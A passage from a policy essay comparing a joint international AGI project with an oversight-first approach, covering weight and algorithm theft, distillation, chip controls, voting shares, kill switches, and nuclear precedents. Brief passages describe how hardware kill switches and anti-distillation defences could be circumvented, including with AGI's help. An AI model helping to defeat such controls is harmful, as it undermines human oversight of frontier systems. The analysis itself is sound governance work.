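Supporters would also restrict access. Intelsat shared its technical information, but an AI project could let most members use its models remotely without giving them the weights. It could require strong security from its contractors and from any member that allowed frontier AI work on its territory. Member countries would have less reason to build their own models or release them openly.

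The last point is persuasive in the case of an ally such as Japan or Canada, which might otherwise build a national model. It matters less for a state that the founders exclude because they don't trust it. Supporters add that some spread could be good because it would stop one government or company from holding all the power. That is true of many AI systems, but it is hard to see how spreading a model that can help design a pathogen would be good.

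### What people carry away

Developers can help protect model weights by limiting how much data leaves a building, because the weights are a large file, but this does less to protect a training method, which may be short enough to explain in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways an attacker might obtain such methods, which exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Experts consulted for the paper considered spying through people, and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures, highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

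Stolen training methods can help a developer as much as additional chips. For language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold each year. A thief who obtained a year's worth of improvements could therefore use about 3.3 × 10^26 operations to reach a level of performance that had previously required 10^27. MacAskill's proposed ban begins at 10^27, so the thief's training run would be legal until governments lowered the threshold.

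The Manhattan Project is the usual example of the risk of sharing such knowledge with allies. Klaus Fuchs began spying for the Soviet Union in 1941, while working on Britain's bomb research. He joined the American project as a member of the British mission, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. At Los Alamos he worked on the plutonium bomb, and in 1945 he passed details of its design to a Soviet courier. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of that design.

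The secret would still have leaked if the Americans had worked alone. Belfield points out that several of the atomic spies were American. Fuchs may have been the most useful to Moscow, but his case is better evidence that one government's careless vetting can compromise a whole project.

Apart from spying, the British mission also spread the technology through the knowledge its scientists took home. After the war, the United States denied Britain access to the bomb. Britain then built its own, with the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and tested it in 1952. If a joint AI project broke up, each member would likewise be left with people who knew how to build the most advanced models, and security measures could not prevent that.

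The case of A. Q. Khan is closer to what MacAskill proposes, because it began in a commercial consortium of allied states. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco in the early 1970s to use centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. In 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that was a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, and in 1974 he helped to translate secret German centrifuge designs. He went home at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, and Pakistan used them to build an enrichment plant. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

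MacAskill's project would also contract out its technical work, and its contractors would hire subcontractors. The people who accessed Mythos Preview without permission worked for outside vendors. A treaty can list nine trusted founders and still have no rules about which subcontractors they use, such as those who translate the manuals.

An inspectorate would probably not have stopped Khan either. Nuclear inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, and he took documents and knowledge. Inspectors of data centres would be just as unlikely to notice a researcher who moved abroad and took only what they remembered. They could make the problem slightly worse, because inspectors who understand frontier training well enough to detect cheating would also know enough to help someone cheat. The consultants of 1946 wanted inspectors with that kind of expertise.

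Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard compartmentalisation as the central defence, with each person learning only what the job requires and stricter rules at each higher security level. Rivalry between companies already provides some of this by accident, since an Anthropic employee doesn't normally know OpenAI's methods. A merger would remove that barrier, and one disloyal employee could then carry away the best ideas of several companies. Managers could restrict access within the merged project, but researchers who can't talk to each other work more slowly, and managers who need to stay ahead of rivals would be tempted to lift the restrictions. A merger would probably increase the danger of such leaks at first, while an oversight body could reduce it only modestly.

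### Chips and peaceful promises

Governments can also spread a dangerous technology by supplying it to other countries. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the agreements gave inspectors no right to check. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a May 1974 nuclear explosion that it described as peaceful. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules, but India already had the technology.

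Both orders could repeat this mistake, because both use access to reward cooperation. If MacAskill's project collapsed, each host country could be left with a frontier data centre and people who knew how to run it. Belfield's agency, like the IAEA, would both promote access to the technology and check how countries use it. A country might accept safeguards, import many chips, and later use them for a forbidden training run.

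The Indian case therefore shows the risk of handing over equipment before the checks work, whichever institution does it. The promise was also weak because the parties hadn't clearly agreed whether it allowed a "peaceful" explosion. An AI agreement that permits civilian training and forbids dangerous training could fail in the same way, since one data centre can do both.

Chip suppliers could keep more control over their chips than Canada had over its reactor. Belfield describes chips with deliberately slow connections to one another, which a buyer could use for ordinary work but not easily join into a cluster for frontier training. Other chips might require several parties to approve a large training run cryptographically before it could start. If engineers can make such features hard to remove, exporters could sell widely without giving away the ability to train frontier models. The features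 need more development and would not affect chips already sold.

Putting oversight first does more to stop dangerous AI from spreading through chip purchases. A joint project controls only the chips it owns, and perhaps those it can buy before others do. A chip registry and rules for exporters cover every large buyer, including any future members of the project, and governments could have both working before deciding who should host the project's data centres.

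### Models that nobody has to steal

A rival can copy much of what a model does by asking it millions of questions and training another model on the answers, a method called distillation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of doing this on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies said the companies hid behind resellers and a grey market of proxies, and shortened their development times considerably. The agencies belong to one side of the rivalry, and their claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy is harder to establish than the copying itself.

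*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's own report, describes a defence against copying AI models. Anthropic now rewrites some of its model's visible reasoning into shorter summaries, which are less useful to anyone trying to copy the model. In the company's tests, this clearly reduced a copied model's gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The defence applied only to one model, Fable 5, and Anthropic called it "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round it.

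A project with no competitors could sell access to fewer people, which would help stop dangerous AI from spreading. But MacAskill's proposal includes a promise of cheap access for every country in good standing, and that promise is one of the main reasons for outsiders to cooperate. The project could limit what these countries ask the AI and how often, though tighter limits would make the promise less valuable to a country that has given up its own frontier training.

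Closing this route also makes others more attractive. Anthropic warned in its report that better checks on customers and stronger defences against distillation give a rival more reason to steal the weights. Chip controls presumably have a similar effect. Governments that restrict access and exports but leave security at level 3 may only change how the technology spreads, so an oversight body should raise standards for all three together.

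Open release spreads dangerous AI most widely, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, and a delay of a few months gives little protection once a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* tested several open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. These models performed worse than Anthropic's best models but often still showed worrying abilities.

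MacAskill's project would release model weights only with the special majorities it requires for major decisions. This rule is sensible for the project's own models, but the leading open-weight developers include Chinese companies that would be outside the project. If the founders shut China out of AI trade because it continued frontier training, Chinese companies might release even more weights to win users abroad.

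An oversight body without China would have the same gap, but it would need a smaller concession from Beijing to close it. A Chinese company could keep training and selling frontier models if it agreed to test them before release and withhold the weights of any that could help someone make a biological weapon. MacAskill would ask the company to stop frontier training. China is more likely to accept the narrower request because it has its own reasons to fear a terrorist with such a model.

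Governments would gain more from agreeing early on rules for releasing model weights than on controls they can add later. They can still tighten security at a data centre or switch off a customer's access, but they can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

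## Who gains and loses bargaining power under each order

The terms governments negotiate, such as rules on releasing model weights, depend on what each state can offer or withhold at the time. Their bargaining power is likely to change a great deal as AI improves. A state that wants to build AGI needs chips, chipmaking machines, researchers, electricity, money and customers, and other countries have plenty of all of these. A state that already has AGI may need far less from other countries, because AGI could do the research and much of the other work.

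Some invented numbers illustrate why this makes early promises hard to keep. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the United States if its allies cooperate and 75 if they don't. The allies can ask for up to 25 in return for their help. Say they settle for 15, which leaves the United States with 85 instead of 75. Once AGI exists, losing the allies' cooperation might reduce its value by only 5, so the United States would have 95 if it broke its promise and 85 if it kept it. The allies therefore need a way to impose a loss of at least 10 for a breach, or they have to collect what they want before AGI exists.

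Under either order, a state that acquires AGI could break its commitments to other countries, but this problem is worse if the joint project comes first. The partners then contribute early and receive most of their reward, such as profits, votes and protection, after AGI exists. Starting with oversight gives other countries inspections and limits sooner. A state with AGI could still expel the inspectors, but everyone would know that it had.

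| Stage | If the project comes first | If oversight comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before any agreement | Allies can refuse chips, machines and people; the United States can threaten to go ahead alone | Chip suppliers can offer to enforce rules; the United States and China can keep inspectors out |
| While states build the institution | Allies have paid in and stopped their own frontier training, so leaving costs them more | Developers keep working, so the leading states keep most of their power; inspectors gain experience |
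| Just before AGI | Partners can block deployment or use kill switches | Inspectors can raise the alarm, and suppliers can stop selling chips |
| After AGI | The state that hosts the AI may need nobody | The state that has AGI may need nobody, but rivals may still have developers of their own |

### What allies can withhold

The allies' fallback, a joint project without the United States, may be weak, but they also have leverage because they can withhold resources from an American project. Belfield points out that even if the fallback never produced a good model, withholding those resources would slow the American project relative to China's, which Washington would want to avoid.

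This leverage may already be shrinking. The United States has been subsidising domestic chip factories, including some owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Belfield was unsure in 2024 how well this would work, since TSMC planned to keep its most advanced production in Taiwan. If it does work, a refusal by Asian suppliers will hurt the United States less each year. Foreign suppliers also depend on the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, but it builds their light source in California, so the Netherlands could not sustain an embargo for long if Washington imposed its own in response.

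Allies that joined Belfield's partnership would have little formal power. Belfield considers deciding by consensus, by one vote per country, or by votes weighted by funding, and thinks each could cause deadlock or let the United States be outvoted. Washington would therefore probably keep the final say. The allies could still complain or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

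An ally's threat to leave is strongest early on. The partners would pay for one generation of chips at a time, so Washington would have to ask for more money every year or two, and the allies could attach new conditions each time. This would give them more leverage than paying everything at the start. But the data centres would be in the United States under American guard, so an ally that left would withdraw its future contributions and very little else. Those contributions would matter less as the project came closer to AGI.

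### Forming a coalition first

In the Forethought note, MacAskill advises a small group of democracies to agree among themselves before they strike a deal with the United States. Other countries would be invited afterwards. Meanwhile, advocates inside the United States would persuade Washington to begin talks. MacAskill expects the coalition to have more bargaining power than its members would separately, and to be a more meaningful check on American power once the project exists.

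The reasoning is sound because Washington can deal with isolated countries one at a time. It could offer the Netherlands a seat and leave out Japan, or threaten whichever government was first to refuse. According to *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* in AI Frontiers, an online publication on AI policy, great powers might give middle powers access to AI under exclusive deals, in return for natural resources or manufacturing capacity. (Middle powers are countries with some economic and diplomatic weight, but far less than the United States or China.) Such offers could easily split a coalition, especially if its members contribute different things and fear different rivals.

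Researchers not considering a joint AGI project have reached similar conclusions about cooperation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice of technology. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends partnerships that combine complementary strengths, because no middle power can achieve AI independence by itself.

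MacAskill suggests that democracies outside the United States could gain leverage without any hostile act by buying as many AI chips as possible and promising to use them only in an international project. Washington would then have a reason to join them, to benefit from the chips. The democracies would have to renew the promise with each generation of hardware, and the plan would work only if American companies were short of chips and the US government allowed the exports.

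The coalition also needs time to form, and its leverage is presumably declining in the meantime. If it waits for a larger group or a better treaty, it could have less to bargain with than if four or five suppliers agreed quickly.

### The votes under MacAskill's plan

MacAskill's voting rules are meant to give the allies lasting influence in exchange for their early help. If all the equity carries votes, the United States, with 52 per cent, can decide ordinary matters alone, even if everyone else votes against it.

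Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, or 66.7 per cent, and the United States is 14.7 points short. The other eight founders hold 15 points, so all nine together have 67 per cent and need no other votes. If one of the eight with an average share objects, the remaining founders have about 65 per cent and need roughly 1.5 points from non-founders. Outsiders therefore have influence only when the founders disagree. China could buy the whole 23 per cent on offer and still be unable to block a major decision by itself.

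MacAskill's proposal also requires six of the nine founders, or two-thirds, to approve major decisions, so any four can block one. Four average junior founders could do this with only 7.5 per cent of the equity between them. This veto is the allies' best protection, and it doesn't depend on how many shares they can afford. But all eight allies have close security ties with the United States, and four of them would have to defy it at the same time to block a decision it supports.

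The founders' test appears in Forethought's summary of the proposal but not in the draft treaty that follows it, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. The omission looks like an oversight, but it would matter a great deal because some of the equity may carry no votes. Companies and individuals can buy non-voting shares, and the project would sell the outside shares in stages, so many might be unsold at first. The treaty also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so countries that merely stay in good standing may have no vote. If shares without votes are not counted, the American position becomes much stronger.

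| Equity that votes | Total | American share of the votes | Extra equity needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10 points for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 points |
| All except the 23 points on sale to outsiders | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Once 22 percent of the equity carries no vote, the United States reaches two-thirds alone, because its 52 percent is two-thirds of the remaining 78. The draft treaty might therefore give the allies no veto in the project's first years, before outside countries had bought many shares. Any government that took the plan seriously would need to put the founders' test into the treaty itself.

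The draft's definition of a major decision matters just as much. Its list includes choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, releasing its weights, admitting members and amending the treaty, but not starting a training run. The partners would have some advance control over training because they would have to approve a policy linking safeguards to the AI's abilities. Within that policy, however, the United States could decide to train a much more capable model without anyone else's vote.

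Action against a member that broke the agreement would also need two-thirds of the votes. This mostly helps the United States, the largest member, because the others can't reach two-thirds without it. The allies can use their votes to stop the project from doing something, but they would have to rely on physical controls to enforce the agreement against the United States.

### Would the physical controls hold?

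Kill switches and divided weights are meant to deter a country from seizing the project by threatening it with losses. In the invented example, the United States gained 10 by breaking its promise. If it would lose L when a kill switch is triggered, and p is the chance that somebody uses the switch and it works, the threat is sufficient when p × L is at least 10. When the project first develops AGI, the United States might lose 40 if the data centres were disabled, so a 25 per cent chance would be enough. Suppose that a year later it could replace them quickly and would lose only 12. The chance would then have to be about 83 per cent, so the switch would be a weaker threat even if it worked as well as before.

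The switch may become less reliable once someone has AGI, because AGI could help them find a flaw in the switch. Engineers with physical possession of the chips and help from a very capable AI would have a good chance of bypassing the controls even on chips that need a renewed digital licence. A government that planned to seize the project could also buy ordinary chips in advance and keep them elsewhere.

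Leaders would also have to be willing to use the switch. A prime minister who shut down the American half of the project could damage economies that depended on it, including their own country's, and anger the United States, which guaranteed that country's defence. Because the leaders of all the founding countries would have access, more people could use the switch by mistake or in a dispute about something else.

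Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a key so that any six of nine pieces recover it and any five reveal nothing. Dividing the key to the model's weights this way would prevent the United States from unlocking a stored model by itself, but a seizure would probably happen while the model was already unlocked and running on American soil. The contractor's engineers would also know how to train another model. Training one on half the project's chips would take about twice as long as the original run, or less if the methods had improved.

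The draft treaty contains another safeguard, built into the AI itself. Members would limit the written principles that the model learns to follow, so that it could not be loyal to any one country or person. An AGI that refused to help with a seizure would still be an obstacle to anyone who copied it, unless they could retrain it. To rely on this safeguard, the partners would need their own inspectors inside the project before AGI existed, to confirm that the contractor had trained the model as agreed and hidden nothing in it. The safeguard therefore needs verification at least as much as a treaty between rivals does.

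All these controls would have to last through the most dangerous negotiation, which is over the permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI. When Intelsat's members renegotiated, the American share of the votes fell because other countries were catching up. After AGI, the leading country might be pulling away from everyone else and have little reason to accept a smaller share. The partners would do better to settle the most important permanent terms at the start, even though they would lose some of the flexibility MacAskill values.

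### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain's experience with the atomic bomb is a fairly close precedent for an ally that lost its leverage. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in showing that a bomb was possible. Roosevelt wrote to Churchill that October to suggest that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly, but the British were in no hurry to accept. By the following summer the Americans had begun a much bigger effort, and Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". Early in 1943 the United States sharply restricted what it shared.

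Churchill got cooperation restored in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. Britain and the United States each agreed not to use the bomb against third parties, or give them information, without the other's consent. Britain left its post-war commercial rights largely to the American president's discretion. In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed privately that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both decided to end it.

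Congress unilaterally ended the wartime collaboration with the McMahon Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission and banned sharing most atomic information with other countries, including Britain and Canada. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret wartime agreements, and the discovery that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had spied for the Soviet Union had made them more worried about leaks. According to Belfield, the allies mainly handed over research and some scientists to an American project and were excluded from its decisions.

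Britain still had something to trade, because it and the United States jointly controlled uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the Americans have the Congo's output for two years and gave up its right to be consulted about using the bomb. In return it received some technical information on a limited range of subjects. Britain gained far more from having the technology than from having helped to invent it. Full cooperation on weapons came only with an agreement in July 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs and the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik.

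A treaty would be stronger than two leaders' secret promises, since the Senate would have to approve it and its terms would be public. But under American law a later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty inside the United States, so Congress could do the same again. The junior founders would also be in a worse position than Britain in one respect, because they would have agreed to stop their own frontier training and would need years to rebuild what they had given up. Britain's case gives the allies good reason to insist on data centres and working teams in their own countries, even though these make the project harder to secure.

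### How Euratom bargained over its own inspection

A joint project could also use its bargaining power against a later oversight body, as the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) did. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty creating Euratom in March 1957, and it came into force at the start of 1958. Euratom supported joint research, formally owned the most sensitive nuclear material in its members' civilian industries, and had its own inspectors, who could demand access to sites, records and people.

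The IAEA already existed by then, but it had no general right to inspect these countries. During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, the Soviet Union objected that if Euratom did the checking, West Germany and its partners would be inspecting themselves. The Euratom members didn't want a second set of inspectors in their plants, partly to protect their commercial secrets. The Americans and Soviets left the article on inspection blank in the draft they presented in August 1967, and settled it the following January. Under the final text, countries without nuclear weapons could make their agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States", which allowed Euratom to negotiate for its members.

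The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in March 1970. Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons had signed it but held off ratifying until they had acceptable terms. They and Euratom signed an agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, ratified the treaty in May 1975, and brought the agreement into force in February 1977. The IAEA kept the right to verify independently that nobody was diverting material, but it had to take account of how well Euratom's system worked, avoid unnecessary duplication, and do part of its work by observing Euratom's inspectors. Japan then asked for and received comparable treatment for its national system.

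An international AI project would very likely make demands similar to Euratom's. It would have its own auditors and many secrets, and it could argue that outside inspectors should check the auditors' work and stay away from the models. This would not necessarily be harmful, since Euratom's records and trained inspectors were useful to the IAEA, and two sets of inspectors can notice more than one. But Euratom's negotiations with the IAEA lasted years, which is a long time in AI development, and one exception led to a request for another.

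The AI project would also have more bargaining power than Euratom did. Euratom's members wanted a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union both cared about, and neither superpower belonged to Euratom. The United States would be the majority owner of MacAskill's project, so if the project refused inspection, the world's most powerful state would be on its side and a new agency would have no obvious way to insist. If the agency came first, governments could refuse to found the project unless it accepted the agency's inspectors, while the allies' chips and money were still needed. Before anyone had a finished system to protect, governments could also put in writing how far the agency might rely on internal auditors.

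### Leverage in 2026

Governments experienced dependence on somebody else's AI on a small scale in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company complied by switching both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that the problem justified the order.

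The order made no exception for American allies such as Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Italy (The News International, *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?*, 2026). British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). By Rasser's count in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the models were unavailable for 18 days. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

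The order is strong evidence that the United States can cut off its allies very quickly, but weaker evidence that it wants to use this power to bargain. The government gave security as its reason, and the order hurt American customers too. The immediate damage abroad was limited because few hospitals, power grids or armies depended on these models yet. A similar order in ten years could do much more harm. It would also disrupt a joint project run by an American contractor, since the government could lock out the partners' scientists as it locked out Anthropic's foreign staff. To prevent this, the founding treaty would have to exempt those scientists from export controls, and Congress would have to keep the exemption.

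Other countries can respond by looking for alternatives, as Canada did in 2026 when it joined Europe's supercomputer network, EuroHPC. The network pools European and national money to build large computers that researchers and companies in its member countries can use. Joining gives Canada partners and access to hardware outside the United States, and it might be a modest beginning for the kind of coalition MacAskill has in mind. But Canada still depends on Washington, because even the network's most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, runs on American chips from Nvidia. JUPITER has about 24,000 of them, a small number by the standards of frontier developers. Canada can now more easily train a useful model without an American company's permission, but it could hardly threaten to overtake American companies.

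In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization that would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. China took the plan forward in 2026. The organisation is supposed to promote cooperation on AI and help developing countries gain access to it. The proposal would not let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, so the organisation would not be the kind of oversight body needed to control frontier AI. It could still give other countries more bargaining power. A country that MacAskill's project offered cheap access and a tiny share of the profits could compare that with an offer from Beijing and ask for more. The founders' threat to shut uncooperative countries out of AI trade would also be weaker if China was ready to trade with them.

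### An oversight body without the leading states

Having alternatives helps countries that are deciding whom to join, but it gives them little influence over what American and Chinese developers build. Critics of starting with oversight worry that a body founded without the United States and China would have little to trade. It could write standards for its members to follow, but the leading developers would have no particular reason to let its inspectors in. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging example, because none of the dozens of countries that have joined since 2017 has nuclear weapons.

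Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and experience than most bodies of its kind, but its access is fragile because companies give it their models voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with it until the US government had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. By 11 October Washington had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute was useful enough to regain access, but Washington made the decision both times. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted that because the administration had not published its framework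 for new models, outsiders could not tell whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

An oversight body could have more bargaining power if its founders included the countries that supply chipmaking equipment. Germany signed the September appeal for control of frontier models, and German companies make the mirrors and lasers for ASML's most advanced machines. If the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also belonged, members could refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to countries that rejected inspection, or reserve places in a later joint project for those that accepted it, much as the United States made missile rules a condition of joining the space station. A large group of members could also keep uninspected models out of their markets, but that threat is weaker now because Washington showed in June that it was willing to cut off foreign customers itself.

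The same countries would have even less to trade if they founded a joint project without the leading states. OpenAI could easily ignore a laboratory months or years behind the frontier, but reliable tests and early warnings of incidents would be useful to Washington and Beijing even if neither government had joined the body providing them. This is a fair reason to start small with oversight, as long as the founders leave room for the leading states to join later and decide in advance which rules are not negotiable. The United States and China would both ask for special terms, as Euratom did, and the closer they were to AGI, the stronger their bargaining position would be.
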